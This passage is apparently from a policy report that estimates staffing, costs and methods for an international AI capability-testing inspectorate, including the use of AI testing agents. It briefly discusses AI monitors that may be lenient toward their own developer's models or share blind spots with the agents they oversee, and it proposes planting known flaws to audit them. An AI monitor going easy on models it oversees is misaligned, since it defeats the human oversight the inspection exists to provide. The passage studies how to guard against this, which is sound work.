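A testing agent supplied by a developer under inspection needs the most checking because it may be more lenient with that developer's models. Pistillo and colleagues also note that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they oversee. The inspectorate could plant known flaws, such as a leaked answer or a disguised refusal, in a set of transcripts and count how many the agent catches. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

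Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed cases are enough to estimate a scanner's detection rate to within about 8.5 percentage points. If one transcript in ten contains a real problem, finding 100 cases means reading 1,000 transcripts, which takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Planting 100 flaws instead takes 50 hours, assuming 30 minutes each. The transcripts with planted flaws should come from both the supplier's own models and its rivals' models, to show whether the agent treats them alike.

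Using scanners from two developers also helps. In Mohl and colleagues' study, the two models together caught 61% of unclear answer formats, compared with 45% for the better model alone. A developer trying to hide something would also have to hide it from its competitor's model.

The inspectorate should test its human reviewers with the same planted flaws. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no developer has published such a test of the people who review what its monitors flag.

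### The share of expert-hours that agents can replace

The table applies these findings to a test in one domain that would take people 1,000 hours without agents, within the 750 to 1,550 hours estimated for Britain's AI Security Institute. It counts probing by outside specialists as elicitation. The division of the 1,000 hours and the shares that agents replace are assumptions informed by the studies above.

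| Work | Hours without agents | Replaced, low | Replaced, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 400 | 100 (25%) | 240 (60%) |
| Running | 100 | 70 (70%) | 90 (90%) |
| Grading | 200 | 40 (20%) | 180 (90%) |
| Reading transcripts | 200 | 80 (40%) | 160 (80%) |
| Judging and reporting | 100 | 0 | 10 (10%) |
| Total replaced | | 290 | 680 |
| Work that agents add | | −100 | −100 |
| Net saving | | 190 (19%) | 580 (58%) |

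The 100 added hours consist of 50 for planted flaws, 30 for supervision (an hour each working day for six weeks) and 20 for securing the testing agents. This total is for a sealed test environment and excludes time on call. If two people had to watch every agent session live, as in the security study, 20 sessions of 16 hours would take 640 person-hours. The agents would then add 710 hours of work, 30 more than they replace even in the high case.

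Elicitation affects the total most because it is the largest item and there is little evidence on it. If agents could do 90% of it in the high case, the net saving would rise to 70%. If the developer's agents were so unreliable that people had to repeat all of the elicitation, the net saving in the low case would fall to 9%.

An inspectorate should plan on saving about 20% of experts' hours in biology and up to 60% in cyber. Savings on AI research tests would be close to the biology figure if the tasks are open-ended and close to the cyber figure if a program can score them. For a mixture of the three, 40% is a reasonable middle value in a range of 20% to 60%.

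## How large a staff and budget does the arithmetic give?

An inspectorate that tested 30 models a year in four domains would need about 58 technical staff. With managers, security and support, that comes to 120 to 150 people and $70 million to $80 million a year. About 45 of the 58 would test models and 13 would write the tests, assuming that agents used for testing save 40% of the testers' hours. The length of the test tasks affects the result most. If tasks had to get longer as fast as models have been improving, writing the tests alone could take roughly 50 to 90 people after one year.

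### The formula

The calculation has three steps:

technical staff = (models × domains × hours per domain × share left to people + domains × new tasks × hours per task) ÷ 1,600

total staff = technical staff + testers × (1.4 to 2.1)

cost = total staff × $250,000 × 1.28 + inference cost

The first half of the top line covers testing and the second half covers test design. "Hours per domain" means the hours people would need to test one model in one domain without agents. "Hours per task" covers writing a task, timing people on it and checking it.

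The nuclear inspectorate has 1.4 to 2.1 support staff per inspector. This ratio applies here only to testers, because test designers already do the kind of background work that laboratory staff do for nuclear inspectors. The $250,000 per head is an assumption, but it is close to the nuclear inspectorate's €224,000 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 per euro. The factor of 1.28 adds management and administration.

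The four domains are biology, cyber operations, AI research and influence over people. Britain's AI Security Institute covers similar domains, but states might prefer a different list, perhaps one that includes chemistry.

### How many models came out in a year?

Five US developers released 33 models between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Developer | Models | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | Five Opus models, two Sonnets, Mythos Preview and its three successors |
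| OpenAI | 9 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, five Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 3 | Grok 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Meta | 2 | Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 |

The count leaves out image models, the smallest versions (with names such as "mini" or "Lite"), special modes and adaptations of a model already on the list. It also treats Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as one release when they came out together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of the same model, with different levels of safeguards. One capability test covers both, provided the inspectorate gets the version with fewer safeguards. The calculations below round the count of 33 down to 30.

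A broader definition of a model raises the number quickly. The table uses an assumed 600 hours of human work on each domain after agents have done their share, which comes to 1.5 person-years per model across four domains.

| What the inspectorate tests | Models a year | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Main releases of five US developers | 33 | 50 |
| Also the releases of four Chinese developers | 56 | 84 |
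| Also small versions, modes and adaptations | 72 | 108 |
| Also one early version of each of the 33 main US releases | 105 | 158 |

The four Chinese developers, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, released 23 models in the same period. An agreement that both the United States and China signed could hardly leave these developers out. Most of their models have open weights, so anyone can download them.

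The 16 small versions and modes include GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-6 Astra Pro, both mentioned in 9to5Mac's history of OpenAI's releases. A few hours of testing would probably be enough for most of them, since a small version rarely does better than the large one. Some changes need no capability test. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include an August 2026 update to the document that describes how its models should behave.

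Checkpoints, the early versions of a model, are harder to dismiss because Apollo Research's argument that a model can do harm inside a company before release applies to capabilities too. But testing every checkpoint in full would take more people than testing all the main releases, so the inspectorate could run only a short set of tests on each.

Nobody can count all the versions of open-weight models that other companies make. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cognition trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7. The inspectorate could test the original model, then train it further to see how much ability others could add. Elicitation would take longer for open-weight models, but this would cost far less than finding and testing every version.

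The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a common measure of its size. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. That is about 16 a year before 2027 and 57 a year from 2027 to 2029. If testing each model takes 1.5 person-years, the inspectorate would need 24 testers in the first period and 85 in the second.

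The first of these is half the number of releases counted above, probably because developers often improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. A treaty that set its threshold at 10²⁵ would therefore cover about twice as many models as one set at 10²⁶. The median projections are likely to be too low, according to the paper, because they rely on a database that includes only notable models.

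### A round-number example

Suppose that testing takes 400 hours per model per domain and each domain needs 200 new tasks a year, which take 60 hours each to design. These assumptions are chosen so that testing and test design take equal time.

Testing: 30 × 4 × 400 = 48,000 hours, or 30 person-years

Design: 4 × 200 × 60 = 48,000 hours, or 30 person-years

| Scenario | Testing | Design | Total |
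|---|---|---|---|
| No testing agents | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Agents take over 80% of testing | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Agents take over all testing | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Agents take over 80% of testing, and tasks take four times as long to write | 6 | 120 | 126 |

Even perfect testing agents only halve the staff, because they don't write the tests. If tasks also become harder to write, the inspectorate needs twice as many people as it did without agents.

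### Why the part that agents don't speed up sets the limit

The rule behind this table is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 as an argument about computers. Suppose a fraction f of the work gets k times faster and the rest stays the same. The whole job then gets faster by:

gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

In the example, testing is half the work (f = 0.5). If agents take over 80% of the testing, a fifth of its hours remain, which is equivalent to testing five times faster (k = 5). The gain is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67, so the work needs 60 ÷ 1.67 = 36 staff. As k grows without limit, the gain approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 2 here.

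When agents speed up only a small part of the job, the whole job gets only slightly faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which AI generates designs 20 times faster but generation is only 20% of the work. The whole project then gets 1.235 times faster, and even instant generation would make it only 1.25 times faster. The paper uses the 20% figure as an illustration, not as an estimate for real projects.

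*Between Spark and Silicon* also points out that a project can finish sooner when its tasks overlap, even if the total work is unchanged. This helps an inspectorate, which can write tests months before a model arrives. Agents could therefore cut the weeks of testing before a release by more than they cut the payroll.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. In its framework, agents do the routine work, and the part that needs new human thinking limits the speedup, however many agents there are. Writing a test for an ability nobody has measured before seems clearly to need such thinking. The paper's simulations show what follows from its assumptions but do not test the assumptions themselves.

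*The Novelty Bottleneck* also gives the main counterargument, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use faster tools to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. Suppose the inspectorate in the example keeps all 60 staff after agents take over 80% of testing. Design still takes 30 of them. The other 30 need only 320 hours per model (4 × 80), so they can test 150 models a year instead of 30, enough to cover every release in the broadest count above. Agents are therefore worth having even if they never reduce the headcount, as long as the same tests work on all 150 models.

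Amdahl's law assumes that extra testing cannot make up for missing test design at all. In practice it can a little, since running an old test many more times still yields some information. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general limit for research in which computers can do a share α of the tasks:

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. When σ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit, which is 2 when α is one half. With the same α and the σ of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the largest gain is about 2.5, even with unlimited computing.

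### The base case with sourced values

The round-number example overstates the work of designing tests and understates the work of testing. The next table replaces the example's inputs with values based at least partly on published evidence.

| Input | Round-number example | Base case | Basis for the base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 30 | 30 | Count of releases, rounded |
| Domains | 4 | 4 | Assumption |
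| Testing hours per domain | 400 | 1,000 | UK AI Security Institute's staffing, which suggests 750 to 1,550 |
| Share left to people | 100% | 60% | Middle estimate of what agents save |
| New tasks per domain | 200 | 46 | Replacing about 90% of a 50-task set |
| Hours per task | 60 | 116 | A 16-hour task at METR's rates |

The 116 hours consist of 32 for the writer, 16 for someone to try the task, 48 to time three people on it, and 20 for the inspectorate's own staff. METR's rates may be too low for a realistic cyber network, so the total is probably an underestimate.

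Testing: 30 × 4 × 1,000 × 60% = 72,000 hours, or 45 person-years

Design: 4 × 46 × 116 = 21,344 hours, or 13 person-years

The total is 58 technical staff, compared with 88 (75 testers and 13 designers) without help from agents. Testing is 85% of the work before agents help, so agents could at most cut the staff from 88 to 13. That is a gain of 6.6 times, compared with a limit of two times in the round-number example.

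Amdahl's law still applies here, but its effect depends on how the work divides between testing and design, which nobody has measured. That division will probably change too. If the inspectorate replaced its 16-hour tasks next year with tasks of 58 to 110 hours, in line with METR's two estimates of how fast models' time horizons have grown, design would need 48 to 92 person-years. The largest possible gain from testing agents would then fall to between 1.8 and 2.5 times.

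### Which input matters most?

The table changes one input of the base case at a time and gives the resulting number of technical staff.

| Input | Low value | Staff | High value | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 15 | 36 | 56 | 97 |
| Domains | 3 | 44 | 6 | 88 |
| Testing hours per domain | 750 | 47 | 1,550 | 83 |
| Share left to people | 40% | 43 | 80% | 73 |
| New tasks per domain | 23 | 52 | 200 | 103 |
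| Length of each task | 8 hours | 52 | 110 hours | 137 |

The low value for the number of models is the UK AI Security Institute's average, and the high value adds models from the four Chinese developers. The ranges for domains and new tasks are assumptions.

Task length has the largest effect, and the inspectorate only partly controls it, because it can keep its 16-hour tasks only if member states accept a fixed threshold. Testers would also need more time to review each attempt at a longer task, and the figure of 137 does not include that extra time.

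Cutting the share of testing done by people from 80% to 40% reduces the staff by 30. Member states could save more by not testing the Chinese developers' models or by not lengthening the tasks, but either decision would make the results less useful.

The formula gives 11 technical staff with every input at its low value and about 860 with every input at its high value. Neither extreme is likely, since all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. But a government that funds an inspectorate should expect the first estimate to be off by a factor of two.

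### The budget

In the round-number example, 60 staff at $250,000 each cost $15 million a year. Inference for the tests costs $24 million (30 × 4 × $200,000) at $200,000 per domain, the upper end of the price of a thorough test with tasks of up to about 20 hours. At the lower end, $50,000 per domain, inference costs $6 million, but that leaves little money for the trial runs that elicitation needs.

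Testing agents also use tokens. In the base case, they do work that would take people about 500 hours per domain, including roughly 120 hours of reading transcripts. There appear to be no published costs for a full set of testing agents, so this estimate treats transcript reading and the remaining work separately.

- **Work other than reading:** 380 hours at $59 an hour, the cost of the better security-testing agent in Lin and colleagues' trial, comes to about $22,000 per domain. This assumes that an agent needs as many hours as a person.
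- **Reading transcripts:** a test with 1,000 attempts at 50 million tokens each uses 50 billion tokens, of which about 10% are new text and the rest repeats. Reading 5 billion tokens once at $4 per million costs $20,000, or $40,000 if scanners from two developers each read everything.

The total is about $62,000 per domain, or $7.5 million a year for 120 tests. This raises the inference bill by almost a third, from $24 million to about $31 million. The agents still look like good value. They save 30 testers in the base case, and 42 to 63 support staff if support shrinks in proportion. Together, these staff would cost $23 million to $30 million a year.

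| Part of the base-case budget | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, low | (58 + 45 × 1.4) × $250,000 × 1.28 | $39 million |
| Staff, high | (58 + 45 × 2.1) × $250,000 × 1.28 | $49 million |
| Models under test | 30 × 4 × $200,000 | $24 million |
| Testing agents | 30 × 4 × $62,000 | $7.5 million |
| Total | | $70 million to $80 million |

With week-long tasks, inference alone would cost $120 million to $480 million a year, at $1 million to $4 million per domain. An inspectorate with the base-case budget could run such tests on only a few models, or would have to use a much smaller set of tasks.

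### Comparison with the nuclear inspectorate and a developer

The base-case inspectorate would have 120 to 150 people, about 14% to 18% of the 848 in the IAEA safeguards department. Nuclear safeguards cost €235 million (about $270 million) in 2023, including voluntary contributions and a share of administration, and the AI inspectorate's budget would be 26% to 30% of that. It would spend more per person than the IAEA department because at least 40% of its budget would pay for computing.

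It would also cost slightly less than Britain's AI Security Institute, which has a budget of £66 million (about $88 million). That seems reasonable, since the institute does much more than capability testing but has tested about half as many models a year as the inspectorate would. If anything, the base case seems a little low, because a new international body would need some years to work as efficiently.

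The inspectorate's staff and budget are small beside those of a large developer. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the inspectorate's 58 technical staff would equal about 1% of its workforce. Anthropic has promised to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or $200 million a year, which is two and a half to three times the inspectorate's budget. Anthropic will probably spend part of that money on work outside capability testing.

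### Could states share the tests?

If national institutes wrote half the tasks, the inspectorate would save about 5.5 person-years in the base case, or 9% of its technical staff. It would still need its own staff to check the contributed tasks and keep them secret. The saving grows with task length. With 110-hour tasks, it would be 38 of 137 person-years, or 28%.

A state that contributes a test also knows its answers and could pass them to its own developers. The inspectorate could deal with this by using American tests only on models from outside the United States, and Chinese tests only on models from outside China. But then it would need two tests for each domain, which would use up most of the saving.

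The inspectorate would save more by sharing results than by sharing tests. If it accepted national institutes' results for three quarters of its tests and repeated the rest itself, it would need 11 testers instead of 45. This could work among allies whose institutes already compare methods. It is much less plausible between rivals, because the main reason to create an international inspectorate is that the United States and China would not trust each other's results.

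### Hiring outside experts for busy months

Releases come in clusters. The five US developers released nine of their 33 models in September 2026 and none in January. Testing nine models in one month at 600 hours per domain would take 21,600 hours. The inspectorate's 45 testers together work 6,000 hours a month, so they could do just over a quarter of the testing that month.

Finding enough outside experts would be much harder than paying for them. At €269 an hour, including the staff time needed to recruit and brief each expert, the missing 15,600 hours would cost about €4.2 million. If each expert worked 12.5 hours, the average for OpenAI's testing of GPT-5, the inspectorate would need about 1,250 of them in a single month. If they worked full time, it would need 117, but few virologists or security specialists can leave their jobs for a month at short notice.

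Getting models earlier would help more. If developers supplied each model three months before release, the inspectorate could spread the September peak over the quieter summer. But developers may not have a finished model that early, in which case the inspectorate would have to repeat some tests on the final version.

Outside experts are better suited to test design because it has no release date to meet. About 96 of the 116 hours per task go to writing the task, trying it and timing it, and METR already pays contractors for this kind of work. Contracting all of it out would move 11 person-years off the payroll, leaving 47 technical staff. The inspectorate would still have to pay for the work and find people who can do it.

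### Testing only the most capable models

An inspectorate could reserve full testing for models that set a new record. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capability index and lists the reasoning models that have raised the top score. The first was OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024. Three more models set records over the next seven months, a rate of about five a year.

Fully testing five models a year, rather than all 30, would take 7.5 testers instead of 45. The inspectorate could give the other 25 a quick check of 40 hours per domain, which would take another 2.5 person-years. Adding test designers brings the total to 23 technical staff, or 40% of the base case. More than half would be test designers, so automating testing further would save little.

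This is the largest saving available, but it has serious gaps. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced record-setting reasoning models in those seven months, so no Anthropic model would have had a full test. A single index can also miss a model that is average overall but unusually good at biology. A model slightly below the record may be more dangerous than the record-holder if its weights are open, because nobody can withdraw it or add safeguards once people have downloaded it.

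Testing every developer's strongest model once a year, plus every record-setter and every large open-weight release, would close most of these gaps. With the nine developers above, that might mean 20 models a year. At 1.5 person-years each, plus design work, the inspectorate would need 43 technical staff. This more careful version of the rule would therefore cut the base case by about a quarter instead of 60%.

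### Charging developers

A fee on developers could easily cover the budget. Anthropic's 2026 revenue is about $33 billion, so paying the entire $70 million to $80 million would take about 0.2% of it. If nine developers split the budget, the largest would hardly notice their shares.

The way the fee is set could also affect the workload. A charge per model tested would average about $2.5 million, which might persuade a small open-weight developer to release fewer models or avoid the inspectorate. It would hardly persuade Anthropic to combine its updates into fewer releases, since the company earns $33 billion a year, or more than $2.5 million an hour. A fee based on revenue would avoid penalising small developers but would not reduce the number of models.

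Charging developers also doesn't shorten any of the work. An inspectorate with twice the money could buy more tokens at once and offer better salaries, but it would still need specialists who can write a valid 110-hour cyber task, and the developers paying the fee would be trying to hire them too.
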